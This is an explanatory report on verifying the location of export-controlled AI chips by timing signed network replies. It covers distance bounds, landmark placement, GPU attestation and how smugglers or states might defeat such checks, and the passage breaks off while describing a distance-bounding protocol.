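# Locating AI chips by network delay: how it works, what prototypes show, and how it can be defeated

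## Why chip location is hard to check, and the idea of timing an answer

Delay-based location verification checks roughly where a computer chip is by timing how long it takes to answer a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Osaka within a few thousandths of a second cannot be on another continent, provided the answer really came from that chip. Brass and Aarne worked out the idea for AI chips in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The method has attracted interest for two reasons. The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips, above all to China, and cannot easily find out where the chips go after a sale. Several proposals for international limits on AI development would also require states to account for their chips, and other states would want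 a way to check those accounts.

An AI chip is a data-center processor for training or running large AI models. The best-known examples, Nvidia's H100 and its newer Blackwell line, are graphics processing units (GPUs). The US has controlled exports of such chips since 2022, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) explains that the controls do not target the standard GPUs in gaming PCs. The controls depend on who has a chip and which country it is in. Diversion means moving a lawfully sold chip to a place or user that its export terms forbid. This does not change how the chip works, because it runs equally well anywhere with enough power and cooling.

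Limiting AI development by controlling chips also works only if regulators know about the chips. The usual argument for this approach, repeated in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), is that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large training runs need physical sites that draw a great deal of power, suppliers can withhold chips, and regulators can count operations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes that a verifier follow random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, checking their owners and locations along the way, so that nobody can assemble large numbers of them into an undeclared cluster.

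### How a seller loses sight of a chip

Some customers buy AI chips directly from Nvidia, some from companies that build servers around the chips, such as Dell or Super Micro, and others through distributors, who mostly sell to resellers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, name only a few major distributors but describe the resellers as a diffuse network of small firms worldwide. A foreign reseller who breaks the export terms is liable under American law. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does later unless they had "knowledge" of a plan to divert the chips. They must ask questions if a deal shows warning signs, but Avellar and Grunewald consider it infeasible to trace every chip's full paper trail. Once a foreign company owns the chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces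 export controls, may need a foreign government's cooperation to see the records.

Smugglers use this gap. Grunewald described the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*: a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips lawfully, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. In 2026 the server maker Gigabyte confirmed that servers from a Shanghai data center had first gone to an unnamed Malaysian customer, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*.

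*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) stated that there was no way to know the location or owner of a chip after export. That is no longer quite true, at least for customers who cooperate. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and on 30 November 2026 the company said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the US to provide location information, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*.

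### Other ways to locate a chip

The easiest way to locate a chip is to ask its owner, but the checker then has to trust the party with the most reason to lie. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) study how a customer might check a rented GPU. They treat the cloud provider as the adversary because it may misstate where its data center is or quietly substitute another machine. Shipping papers add evidence from carriers and warehouses, but people can forge them, and Avellar and Grunewald expect document checks alone to work only against opponents of low to moderate sophistication.

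Checking a chip's location by GPS would in effect mean trusting whoever controls the building. A GPS receiver works out its own position, to within about 3 meters in good conditions, and the device then reports the result. The device's report proves only that the receiver picked up signals consistent with a certain place. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, so they can be faked, and the IAPS report cites researchers who built a working imitator for about $200. Inside a data center, the genuine signal often doesn't arrive at all. Brass and Aarne allow that GPS might be enough for owners who have little to gain from cheating and much to lose if caught.

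An IP-address lookup uses the numerical address that every machine needs on the internet. Public registers link blocks of addresses to organizations and places, so a lookup proves only that a message reached the internet through an address listed in, say, Malaysia. The chip can be in Shenzhen if its owner puts a proxy at that address, a machine that passes on another machine's messages. The checker therefore has to trust both the register and the owner's network. Related methods use nearby wifi networks or phone masts. They would need an antenna with the chip, and Brass and Aarne mention a demonstration attack on this family of methods that cost less than $120.

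Physical inspection gives the strongest evidence of a chip's location. An inspector who finds a working chip with the right serial number knows it was in that room that day, and has to trust little besides his own eyes and the label. But labels can be faked. Avellar and Grunewald recount a 2026 US indictment of three men with ties to Super Micro, who allegedly set out non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for machines already on their way to China. Inspectors can defend against this by powering up the equipment and having it identify itself cryptographically, though this makes each visit longer. Ansari notes that inspections take a great deal of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring, and Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports. Video inspection is cheaper, but the checker has to trust a camera feed, which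 the site's staff could replace with a synthetic one.

Avellar and Grunewald also describe an untried variant in which BIS names a chip by serial number and gives its owner 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby US embassy or consulate. A chip that arrives in time was probably in the country when BIS made the request. The embassy still has to check that it received the requested chip and not another with a copied label.

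### Timing a signed answer

The delay-based check relies on a measurement that the checker makes itself, so the checker doesn't have to trust the owner. The only cryptography it needs is the digital signature. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret number, called the device key, and records a matching public number. The chip can use its device key to compute a signature for any message. The signature is a string of digits that depends on both the message and the key. Anyone with the public number can test whether a signature fits a message, and the test fails if even one digit of the message has changed. The public number can't be used to produce a signature or work out the device key. Nvidia's H100 already contains such a key and uses it for attestation, a signed statement about the chip's identity and the state of its firmware that others can check against the manufacturer's records.

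The check then runs in five steps.

1. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a challenge, which is a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its device key and returns the signature.
3. The landmark measures the round-trip time, from sending the challenge to receiving the answer, in milliseconds (ms).
4. The landmark checks the signature against the public number on record for that chip.
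5. From the round-trip time the landmark computes a distance bound, the greatest distance at which the signer can be.

Without the random number, a smuggler could collect signed answers in advance and leave them on an ordinary computer next to the landmark. The chip does not need an accurate clock because the landmark does all the timing. The exchange carries no information about the work the chip is doing, and Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that it would not reveal the chip's exact location either.

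The result proves only that something holding the device key was within a certain distance of the landmark at a certain time. The checker doesn't have to trust anything the owner says, but to conclude that the chip itself was there, it must trust that nobody has copied the key, that the maker's records are right, and that the landmark reports its measurements accurately and is where it should be.

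Brass and Aarne illustrate the result with a landmark in Osaka and measured internet delays. A chip in a Tokyo data center gets a distance bound of 933 km, and they conclude that it cannot plausibly be in China. If the Japanese buyer resells the chip to a company in Shanghai, the answer takes longer and the bound grows to 4,848 km. That distance reaches both China and Japan, so the chip could be in either country. A chip that had never left Tokyo could produce the same bound over a slow or roundabout connection. It would then fail the location check despite being in its permitted place, which is a false alarm.

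Alpay and Alpay note that a host can always add delay but cannot reduce it below the signal's travel time, so a fast answer shows that the machine is near, but a slow one does not show that it is far away. A workable rule therefore has to require a fast answer to a landmark in permitted territory and treat anything else as a reason to investigate. This includes a missing answer, although the chip may only be packed in a crate. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method works only after someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network, so it does not cover shipping and storage.

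Using timing to check location was not new in 2024. Computer scientists had developed most such schemes for cloud customers who feared that a provider might move their data abroad to save money, and so had assumed a fairly mild kind of cheating. In January 2024, *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, proposed that secure mechanisms on AI chips could help enforce export controls and, later, international agreements. Aarne, who co-wrote that report, and Brass combined this proposal with the timing schemes.

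Their most useful step was to separate finding a chip that could be anywhere in the world from showing that a chip is not in a restricted country. The first is difficult because internet routes are indirect and delays can't be converted reliably into distances; they put the precision of delay-based methods at 10 to 1,000 km. The second is much easier, and they recommended adding that function to chips as soon as possible. They thought several dozen landmarks would be enough, at a total cost under $1 million for several years. That now looks low, since Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually, though this is still small compared with the revenue from the chips.

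### Three opponents

How much the check is worth depends on who is trying to defeat it, and three opponents are worth keeping apart.

Smugglers buy chips lawfully and resell them where the export terms forbid it, using shell companies, false labels and forged papers. They do not run the data centers where the chips end up, and after the sale they cannot control how the chips respond to a challenge.

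A data-center operator who cooperates in diversion has far more ways to interfere with a location check. The operator controls the servers around the chips and the network at the site, and so can delay or block messages, or stage a room for inspectors. An operator with a lawful site in one country and diverted chips in another can also set up a relay, which forwards a challenge to a distant chip and returns its answer.

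A state also has laboratories and controls its own networks. Ansari expects states to be able to open a chip, probe its circuits and even edit them, but considers it economically implausible that they would do this to thousands of chips one at a time. He worries more that a state could insert a backdoor during design or manufacturing, which would affect an entire production run. A state can also lay or commandeer fast private lines, and the IAPS report warns that a state could physically access any landmark on its territory and make the landmark report false times.

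CNAS and IAPS instead sort attackers into minimally, covertly and openly adversarial, by how much they will spend and how much they fear discovery. The smuggler and the cooperating operator both count as covert, although only the operator can interfere with the timing. A state might be covert if it has signed an agreement and wants to appear to keep it, or open if it is under another country's export controls and doesn't care who knows. Brass and Aarne thought that even an imperfect check would probably deter covert attackers, who would struggle to keep their false locations plausible all the time, but they had no trial to base this judgment on.

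## How a round-trip time limits distance

It takes only a short formula to turn a round-trip time into a distance. Suppose the chip is d kilometers from the landmark. The challenge travels at least d on the way out and the signature at least d on the way back, so if no signal can go faster than v, the travel takes at least 2d/v. The chip also needs some time to compute the signature. Let τ be the least time it could possibly need, and T the round-trip time on the landmark's clock. T cannot be smaller than 2d/v + τ, and rearranging this gives the distance bound:

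d ≤ v(T − τ)/2

The bound holds even if the two legs of the trip take different amounts of time. If the challenge goes out over a fast cable and the signature comes back over a slow one, each leg still takes at least d/v.

Designers of contactless cards and radio tags use the same reasoning, which they call distance bounding. Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, says these protocols establish that whoever holds a secret is within a given radius, assuming information cannot travel faster than light. He wanted to check distances of meters or less, which takes special circuits because light covers a meter in about three billionths of a second. Locating AI chips requires much less precision. A timing error of a hundredth of a millisecond moves the bound by at most 1.5 km, so an ordinary server can take the measurement.

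### Which speed to assume, and how much time to deduct

Light travels about 300 km per ms in a vacuum, so each ms of round-trip time (T) allows 150 km. Light in glass fiber is about a third slower. *Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* (Gueye, Ziviani and colleagues, 2004) gives the usual rule of thumb of 100 km of cable per ms of round trip. *Disjoint in Name Only* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure of 102 km for single-mode fiber.

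A distance bound based on the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per ms, cannot exclude the chip's true location, even if a cheater uses a link faster than fiber. Radio waves in air travel at almost that speed, and some satellites pass signals to one another by laser. Most long-distance internet traffic runs through fiber at about 200 km per ms, or 100 km of distance per ms of round-trip time. If a checker assumes the fiber speed and the signal actually travelled at 300 km per ms, the bound is a third too small and may exclude the chip's true location. *Rooting Out Incorrect RIPE Atlas Probe Geolocations* (2024) tests whether internet measuring devices are where their owners registered them by looking for replies too fast for fiber. It exempts devices on the Starlink satellite network because their replies may be that fast even when their registered locations are correct.

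The same caution applies to τ. It should be the least time the chip could need to sign, not the time it normally takes, because the owner may be able to make it answer faster. According to the slides for *An optimal distance bounding protocol based on pre-computation*, a radio tag's processing time has to be very short because an adversary could otherwise overclock the tag, meaning run it faster than its designers intended. If a landmark deducts 3 ms for signing and a smuggler gets the signature out in 2 ms, he can keep the chip up to 150 km beyond the computed bound.

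Each millisecond the checker deducts without justification lets a cheater's chip be up to 150 km farther away than the bound allows, or 100 km if the cheater has only fiber. Setting τ to zero prevents this. The signing time then counts as travel time, which makes the bound larger than necessary but never wrong.

Both of these safe choices make an honest owner's chip more likely to fail the check, because a larger bound is more likely to reach forbidden territory. After experimenting with real ping times, IAPS guessed that the vacuum-speed bound might wrongly fail chips in more than half of cases. IAPS did not measure this rate, which must depend heavily on where the landmarks are.

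### An easy city and a hard one

Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a valid answer after 8 ms. Even if the signal spent all 8 ms traveling at the speed of light in a vacuum, the signer is within 1,200 km, or within 800 km if the signal went by fiber. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away. An answer from there would take at least 17 ms at vacuum speed and 26 ms through a perfectly straight fiber, so the chip is not in Shenzhen.

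The export controls cover all of China, though, and Hainan island is closer, at just under 2,000 km. The landmark should therefore accept only answers that arrive within about 13 ms. For a chip on the other side of town, travel would use very little of that time and leave perhaps 10 ms for signing and network delays, so the safe assumptions make the test hardly any harder to pass in Singapore.

However, the 8 ms answer does not show that the chip is in Singapore, because Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta and Ho Chi Minh City are also within 1,200 km. To tell Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait, a landmark would need an answer in well under 0.2 ms.

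Hanoi is much harder, because the Chinese border is only about 140 km away. A landmark in the city has to receive the answer within about 0.9 ms at vacuum speed, or 1.4 ms at fiber speed. If 20 km of cable separate the chip from the landmark, the round trip through the cable takes 0.2 ms, which under the vacuum-speed limit leaves about 0.7 ms for every router on the way and for the signature. A chip that takes longer than that to sign can never pass, even if its owner is honest. The checker can't solve this by deducting the signing time, because deducting just 1 ms too much would understate the chip's maximum distance by 150 km, which is more than the distance to the border.

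The same calculation gives the following limits for other cities. The distances are straight lines to mainland China or Hainan and exclude the disputed islands in the South China Sea.

| Landmark in | Nearest Chinese territory | Latest safe answer, vacuum speed | Latest safe answer, fiber speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | about 1,980 km | 13.2 ms | 19.8 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur | about 1,870 km | 12.5 ms | 18.7 ms |
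| Tokyo | about 1,080 km | 7.2 ms | 10.8 ms |
| Taipei | about 170 km | 1.1 ms | 1.7 ms |
| Hanoi | about 140 km | 0.9 ms | 1.4 ms |

Malaysia, the third country usually named in accounts of smuggling, is one of the easy cases. Europe also has hard cases. IAPS puts Gdansk, in Poland, about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, and light in a vacuum would make that round trip in less than 0.7 ms.

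### Why a slow answer proves little

Replies take longer than the formula's minimum, often much longer, partly because cables don't run in straight lines. They follow coasts and railways, and old commercial agreements also influence their routes. IAPS traced a packet from Moscow to New York that went through St. Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering about 11,050 km between cities 7,500 km apart. Each router also adds processing time, and packets wait in queues when traffic is heavy.

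Some delays are specific to one place. Gueye and colleagues found that all traffic to a machine in Porto apparently went through Lisbon first, so delays from the rest of Europe to Porto matched those to Lisbon plus 5 ms. Timing alone could place the machine only within a region of about 57,000 square kilometers, roughly two-thirds the size of Portugal. Delays to Pullman, Washington, and Bozeman, Montana, similarly looked like delays to Seattle with 10 and 15 ms added.

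These effects can only lengthen T. Gueye and colleagues built their method on the fact that a signal never takes less than the time light would need over the shortest path. The extra time can outweigh the effect of distance. IAPS cites an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly more than between Seoul and Bratislava, which are about nine times as far apart.

The longer the round trip, the fewer locations it rules out. Ye, Ryan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* that a 100 ms round trip at fiber speed allows a distance of up to 10,000 km, and a circle of that radius covers about half of the Earth's surface. At the speed of light in a vacuum, a 67 ms round trip gives the same radius, and with a round trip of about 133 ms the chip could be anywhere on Earth.

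### Combining several landmarks

On a map, a distance bound is a disc centered on the landmark. If three landmarks each measure the round-trip time to the same chip, the signer must be in the area where all three discs overlap. Two discs may each include part of China while their overlap lies entirely outside it, so a group of landmarks can sometimes show that a chip is outside China when no single landmark could. *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers* (2026) applies the same test to commercial databases of internet addresses by checking whether each listed location falls inside the overlap.

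Distant landmarks add little information, however. Even over a perfectly straight fiber, a bound based on the speed of light in a vacuum is 1.5 times the true distance. The disc around a landmark 600 km from the chip therefore has a radius of at least 900 km, and real cables make it larger. If the disc around a nearby landmark doesn't show which side of a border the chip is on, discs around several distant ones are unlikely to.

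Alpay and Alpay's tests on rented GPUs illustrate how much a nearby reference machine narrows the possible area. With timings between one GPU and 30 scattered reference machines, the smallest disc had a radius of 3,168 km. The overlap of the discs excluded nine of eleven false locations, but allowed Reykjavik as well as the claimed site in Sofia. Another test used 168 probes of RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices, and the nearest probe got a reply from the rented machine in 0.79 ms. At fiber speed this gives a disc with a radius of 79 km, small enough on its own to rule out any site on another continent. For a different GPU, the nearest usable probe was farther away and the smallest disc had a radius of 298 km.

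At the speed of light in a vacuum, the 0.79 ms round trip would still give a bound of about 118 km, just tight enough for Hanoi. But the probe timed an ordinary network reply from the host computer, with no signature from the GPU, so 0.79 ms is a best case that leaves out the time for signing.

### A proof and a best guess

Much of the published work on locating machines by delay estimates where a machine most probably is, rather than how far away it could be. The classic method is constraint-based geolocation, which Gueye and colleagues developed with uses such as targeted advertising and regional limits on content in mind. The physical bound on distance was too loose for these uses, so they replaced it with a tighter one estimated from measured delays.

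Each landmark first measures its delay to all the other landmarks, whose positions are known, and plots delay against distance. It then fits a "bestline", the straight line that stays below all the points but as close to them as possible. This line describes the fastest connections the landmark has observed. When the landmark measures its delay to an unknown machine, it uses the line to convert that delay into a distance, which becomes the radius of a disc centered on the landmark. The method estimates the machine's location as the center of the area where all the discs overlap.

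Gueye and colleagues tested this on 42 machines in Western Europe and 95 in the United States, treating each machine in turn as the one to be located. The median error was 22 km in Europe and 95 km in the US, and the overlap always contained the true position. The machines were cooperative and on good networks, and the researchers warned against assuming the results would hold elsewhere.

The line makes the discs smaller in two ways. Its slope usually corresponds to a speed well below that of light in fiber, and it usually starts above zero because every observed connection has some fixed local delay. The landmark subtracts this delay from each new measurement before converting it to a distance. For example, if a line started at 4 ms and rose by 1 ms for every 75 km, an answer after 10 ms would give a limit of 450 km, compared with physical bounds of 1,000 km at fiber speed and 1,500 km at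 vacuum speed. Like subtracting τ, subtracting the 4 ms carries a risk, because a machine whose connection lacks the usual local delay may be outside the disc.

Gueye and colleagues recognized that the method would fail on a connection better than any the landmarks had observed, but they considered this very unlikely. More recent measurements by Ye and colleagues suggest that it happens quite often. For 20 days in August 2026, they ran 42 vantage points in 29 countries and timed the machines that contacted them while scanning the internet. Nearly 63,000 of these machines contacted three or more vantage points. For 11% of them, no point lay inside all the fitted discs, so at least one disc must have been too small. The share rose to 36% for machines that contacted twenty or more vantage points, because each additional disc could also be too small. Ye and colleagues attribute this mostly to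 connections faster than any between their own vantage points, and to internet addresses shared by several machines in different places.

They also used the plain fiber-speed bound to refute claimed locations, which takes only one vantage point. They found that commercial databases had put 6,852 of the 113,655 addresses tested in impossible places, and concluded that their method is better at refuting claims than at finding machines. *WHEREIS* (2026), an audit of where organizations register their internet addresses, uses delays only to show that an address is not in a particular region of the world.

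Proposals for AI chips have not always kept the two questions apart. A later IAPS design converts delays into distances with a curve fitted so that about 95% of the observed distances fall below it, which means that roughly one pair of landmarks in twenty is farther apart than the curve allows. This may be acceptable for deciding which chips to look into first, but it can't prove that a chip is in permitted territory, because the 5% error rate doesn't apply to an opponent who deliberately arranges an unusually good connection. *VerLoc* (2021), a system in which the computers of a network check one another's positions, separates its outputs more clearly into a most likely location, a decision on whether the machine is in the claimed area, and a score for how far to trust the result. In a trial with several thousand machines, its median error was 60 km. A best guess this accurate would help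 investigators look for a missing chip, but it would be a poor basis for clearing a chip in Hanoi.

### Where landmarks must stand

A landmark should be close to the chips and, preferably, far from the forbidden territory, but closeness matters more. If the checker moves the Hanoi landmark 100 km south, the border is 240 km away and the vacuum-speed limit rises from 0.9 to 1.6 ms. But light now needs at least 1 ms to reach the chip and return through fiber, which leaves only 0.6 ms for everything else. With the landmark 280 km south of the city, the fiber round trip takes up the whole limit, so a chip could pass only with a perfect connection and an instant signature. Under the vacuum-speed rule, the cable from landmark to chip must be shorter than two-thirds of the distance from the landmark to forbidden territory, and in practice a good deal shorter to allow for connection delays and signing.

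This explains why the plans distribute landmarks so unevenly. IAPS thought that a few landmarks each would be enough for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe. In East Asia, parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe, it thought a single landmark might cover only one metropolitan area. The later design includes especially dense coverage near the borders between Taiwan and China and between the two Koreas. Avellar and Grunewald would put landmarks in or near the main data-center hubs.

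A landmark server may be in the same city as the chip and still be far away by cable, because internet providers in countries with less developed networks may send domestic traffic abroad and back. The later IAPS design therefore recommends placing landmarks in data centers with direct links to the chip owners' internet providers, and avoiding sites whose traffic first passes through a private backbone.

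*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for AI hardware with built-in verification, suggests that one such device could act as the landmark for another. If the two are very close together, the measurement can be very precise. This would be the most promising arrangement for a border city, but somebody has to make sure that the landmark device stays where it is supposed to be, and it may be in a building that the chip owner controls.

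The same concern applies on a smaller scale to every landmark, because an error in its recorded position shifts the whole disc. When Alpay and Alpay timed their rented machine, one of 169 RIPE Atlas probes reported an answer in under 1 ms although its registered position was far away. The probe was evidently not where its operator had said, and they discarded it because its result conflicted with those of the other 168. A rule that clears a chip after one fast answer to one landmark has no other measurements to expose such an error. Ye and colleagues allowed for the problem with a margin of 50 to 300 km, depending on how certain they were of a vantage point's position. Even a 50 km margin would cut the limit in Hanoi from 0.9 to 0.6 ms.

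Landmarks inside China would not help much. A fast answer to a server in Shenzhen would prove that the chip was nearby and that somebody had broken the export terms, but the chip's holder could easily avoid giving this proof by delaying the answer or not responding.

### Repeated measurements and the time limit

A queue may delay any single measurement, so landmarks normally take several and keep the shortest time. The later IAPS design suggests 20 in a row, and *WHEREIS* takes the minimum of up to 60 replies. Keeping the minimum is sound because every honestly measured T gives a valid bound, and the smallest T gives the tightest one. The extra attempts don't help a cheater, because none of them can take less time than light needs for the round trip.

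The checker has to use the minimum round-trip time from recent measurements only, because an old measurement shows only where the chip was at the time. If the landmark kept the lowest time it had ever recorded, an owner could pass once, ship the chip abroad, and keep passing.

A chip fails the check if its round trip takes longer than a chosen time limit. Lowering the limit catches more chips that have moved but also produces more false alarms. In the IAPS figures for a landmark in Osaka, the round trip took about 9.3 ms for a chip in Tokyo and about 48.5 ms for one in Shanghai, so the two are easy to tell apart on ordinary connections. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, and light can travel that distance and back in 9.1 ms in a vacuum or 13.6 ms in a straight fiber.

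With a limit of 9 ms, a pass would prove that the chip was not in Shanghai, but the chip that was really in Tokyo would narrowly fail. With a limit of 13 ms, the Tokyo chip would pass, and a chip in Shanghai could pass only over a link faster than fiber. A limit of 40 ms would rarely produce a false alarm in Japan and would still catch the Shanghai chip on its ordinary connection, but anyone with a reasonably direct fiber line from Shanghai to Osaka could pass. The right limit therefore depends on who is trying to evade the check. A smuggler who has sold the chip and gone home will not lease a line, but a data-center operator or a state might.

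Ruling out all of China from Osaka is harder. The nearest part of China, at its border with Russia and North Korea, is only about 960 km away. The fiber-speed bound of 933 km that IAPS calculated for the Tokyo chip falls less than 30 km short of that point, and the vacuum-speed bound of 1,400 km extends far beyond it. Changing the time limit can't fix this, but a landmark in Tokyo would, because it could accept replies of up to about 7 ms from chips in the same city and still rule out China.

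To avoid acting on one bad reading, the later IAPS design compares measurements over hours or days and flags a chip only if the suspicious readings persist. This helps prevent false alarms caused by temporary queues, but not those caused by a cable that takes a permanent detour. All the chips in one building generally share that detour, so these false alarms tend to affect a whole data center at once. IAPS also suggested watching for a sudden change in a chip's usual delay, which might mean that someone has moved the chip or only that its data center has changed internet provider.

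## How the chip proves that it is the one answering

The distance bound applies to whatever produced the answer. To apply it to a particular chip, the checker needs an answer that only that chip could have produced, and only after the challenge arrived. Nvidia's data-center GPUs can already sign such answers, but Nvidia built the feature for confidential computing, a mode that lets customers process private data on a rented server without trusting the server's owner. The customer uses it to check that the GPU is genuine and runs unmodified firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. Speed matters much less for this than for a location check, because the customer only needs the result before sending any data.

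### From the factory key to a signed report

Nvidia has published few details of how this works. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of it for the H100. They intercepted messages between Nvidia's software and the chip and compared them with the company's patents.

At the factory, Nvidia burns a unique device key into fuses on each chip. Nobody can change the key afterwards, and only a security processor inside the GPU can read it. Nvidia also signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.

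The GPU signs attestation reports with a second key, the attestation key, which it derives during startup from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware. Each measurement is a hash, a short number computed from a piece of software or a setting. Any change to the software or setting changes the hash. The device key signs a certificate for the attestation key. Since new firmware can lead to a new attestation key, a checker who wants to recognize the same chip for years should keep a record of the device key's certificate.

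Attestation then takes four steps.

1. The verifier, which is whoever wants the proof, sends a fresh random number and collects a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the certificates for its attestation key and device key. The driver, Nvidia's control software on the host, supplies three more that lead up to Nvidia's root certificate.
2. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver. It checks each signature in the chain and asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. As Nvidia's *GPU Claims* explains, this query contains a random number too, so that nobody can replay an old reply.
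3. The GPU returns a signed report with 64 measurements of its firmware and configuration, along with the versions of its driver and firmware. The signature also covers the verifier's random number, so a host cannot reuse an earlier report.
4. The verifier checks the signature, downloads Nvidia's signed list of expected values for those versions, and compares them with the measurements.

A genuine chip can fail the last step. Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel and keep working, but this changes their measurements. Nvidia warned that drivers older than version 550.127.05 do not recognize the repair as legitimate, so attestation fails. The signature still identifies the chip. A location check should therefore evaluate the signature and the measurements separately. Unexpected measurements should prompt an investigation but should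 not count as evidence that the chip has moved.

### What the chip signs and what the host carries

Sources disagree about which processor inside the GPU produces the signature. According to Nvidia's patents, it is a security processor called SEC2, while a 2023 talk at Nvidia's GTC conference said it was the Foundation Security Processor. A developer's post on Nvidia's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, names the GPU System Processor. Gu and colleagues argue that it makes no difference to security whether SEC2 or the Foundation Security Processor produces the signature.

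The host does everything else. In the developer's account, software on the server passes the random number to Nvidia's management library, which passes it to the driver, which requests signed measurements from the GPU. The answer returns the same way and leaves through the server's network card. The later IAPS design has the server's CPU run the network protocol because most AI accelerators cannot. It limits the CPU to relaying messages that the accelerator has signed.

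Some Nvidia network cards can also attest to their identity, according to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. A card might answer sooner than a GPU because it is the first part of the server that the challenge reaches. But its signature would locate only the card, and an owner could ship the GPUs elsewhere and leave the card behind.

### Why the timed answer must contain the signature

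Suppose a landmark in Kuala Lumpur requests an attestation report, without timing it, and then times a series of pings to the same address. The operator has moved the GPUs to Shenzhen and left a cheap computer in their place. This computer forwards the attestation request to Shenzhen, returns a genuine report a little later, and answers the pings itself within 2 ms. The operator passes both parts of the check, which show only that the GPU is running somewhere and that a computer is in Kuala Lumpur.

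Published designs have not ruled out this mistake. The 2024 IAPS report treats measuring distance and proving identity as two components and leaves many questions about identity to later research. In the later design, the chip authenticates itself over an encrypted connection before the landmarks time their pings. Even if the pings travel inside that connection, a reply shows only that the responder holds the connection's key, and the CPU holds that key because it runs the connection. Avellar and Grunewald describe the pings as empty messages, so they contain nothing for the chip to sign.

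Alpay and Alpay put round-trip times and a fingerprint of the rented GPU in the same certificate, and use a hash to make later changes to any part of the record detectable. But the timed replies came from the rented machine as a whole, and the hash cannot prove that the GPU was in that machine.

The problem is smaller where the manufacturer mounts the CPU and GPU together. IAPS notes that this limits the distance between them, so a timed answer from the CPU also locates the GPU, provided nobody can copy the CPU's key.

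For other servers, the simplest solution is to time the attestation itself, from sending the random number to receiving the signed report. A computer in Kuala Lumpur would then have to wait for the signature from Shenzhen, so the measured time would include the trip to Shenzhen and back. But it would also include the time the GPU takes to sign.

### How long signing takes

Signing time counts as travel time unless the checker can deduct it as τ in the formula d ≤ v(T − τ)/2. If signing takes 10 ms and the checker cannot justify deducting any of it, the bound grows by 1,000 km at fiber speed or 1,500 km at vacuum speed. In Singapore, where the vacuum-speed limit is 13.2 ms, this would leave 3.2 ms for the network. In Tokyo, no chip could pass because signing alone would exceed the 7.2 ms limit.

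A short search found no measurements of the GPU's signing time alone. The closest figure comes from *EnclaveX* (2026), which timed 100 complete attestations of a server with an Intel CPU and an Nvidia H200. They took 1.161 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.031 seconds. The verifier ran on the same machine, so these times include no network delay. At the speed of light in a vacuum, 1.161 seconds would give a distance bound of about 174,000 km, more than eight times the greatest distance between two places on Earth.

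The GPU's signature may account for only a small part of this time, which also includes collecting evidence, getting a separate signed statement from the CPU and verifying everything. A landmark could do the verification after stopping its clock and might not need the CPU's statement.

Measurements on other hardware vary too much to fill the gap. *ExclaveFL* (2024) and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) both timed virtual TPMs, which are software versions of the security chip that holds a computer's keys. *ExclaveFL* measured 4 ms to create and sign a report, while *Proof of Cloud* measured an average of 300 ms per signature. *ExclaveFL* also obtained a signed report from the security processor in an AMD CPU in under 7 ms. If a GPU took 7 ms, a test from a landmark in Singapore would leave about 6 ms for the network. A test from Tokyo would leave almost no time, and a test from Taipei or Hanoi would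 be impossible to pass.

If the time a chip takes to sign varies, it is harder to subtract from the measured delay. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying GPUs by small manufacturing differences instead of keys, using a test that takes about 2.9 seconds. The paper points out that if the computing time varies, an owner can move the chip and hide the extra travel time in that variation. The same applies to signatures. In the *EnclaveX* test, one standard deviation of the total time corresponds to about 3,100 km at fiber speed or 4,700 km at vacuum speed. An owner might also overclock the chip to sign faster, but cannot easily rewrite the signing code because the GPU accepts only firmware signed by Nvidia.

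Taking the shortest of many measurements helps an honest owner by removing some slow signatures, but the checker still doesn't know how fast a determined owner could make the chip sign. If Nvidia could show that no H100 can sign in less than 8 ms, a checker could deduct 8 ms, and a 10 ms signature would widen the bound by only 200 to 300 km. Anyone with an H100 could at least measure the usual signing time and its spread by sending the chip a few thousand requests, and much of the case for timing attestation on existing chips depends on the result.

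### Keeping the slow signature out of the timed step

*Distance-Bounding Protocols* (1993), by the cryptographers Stefan Brands and David Chaum, describes a way to avoid the problem. The answer is split into short replies and a signature, and the verifier times only the replies. With a landmark as the verifier, the protocol would work as follows.

1. The chip chooses a secret string of random bits and sends the landmark a commitment to it. This can be a hash of the string mixed with extra random data, which fixes the string without revealing it.
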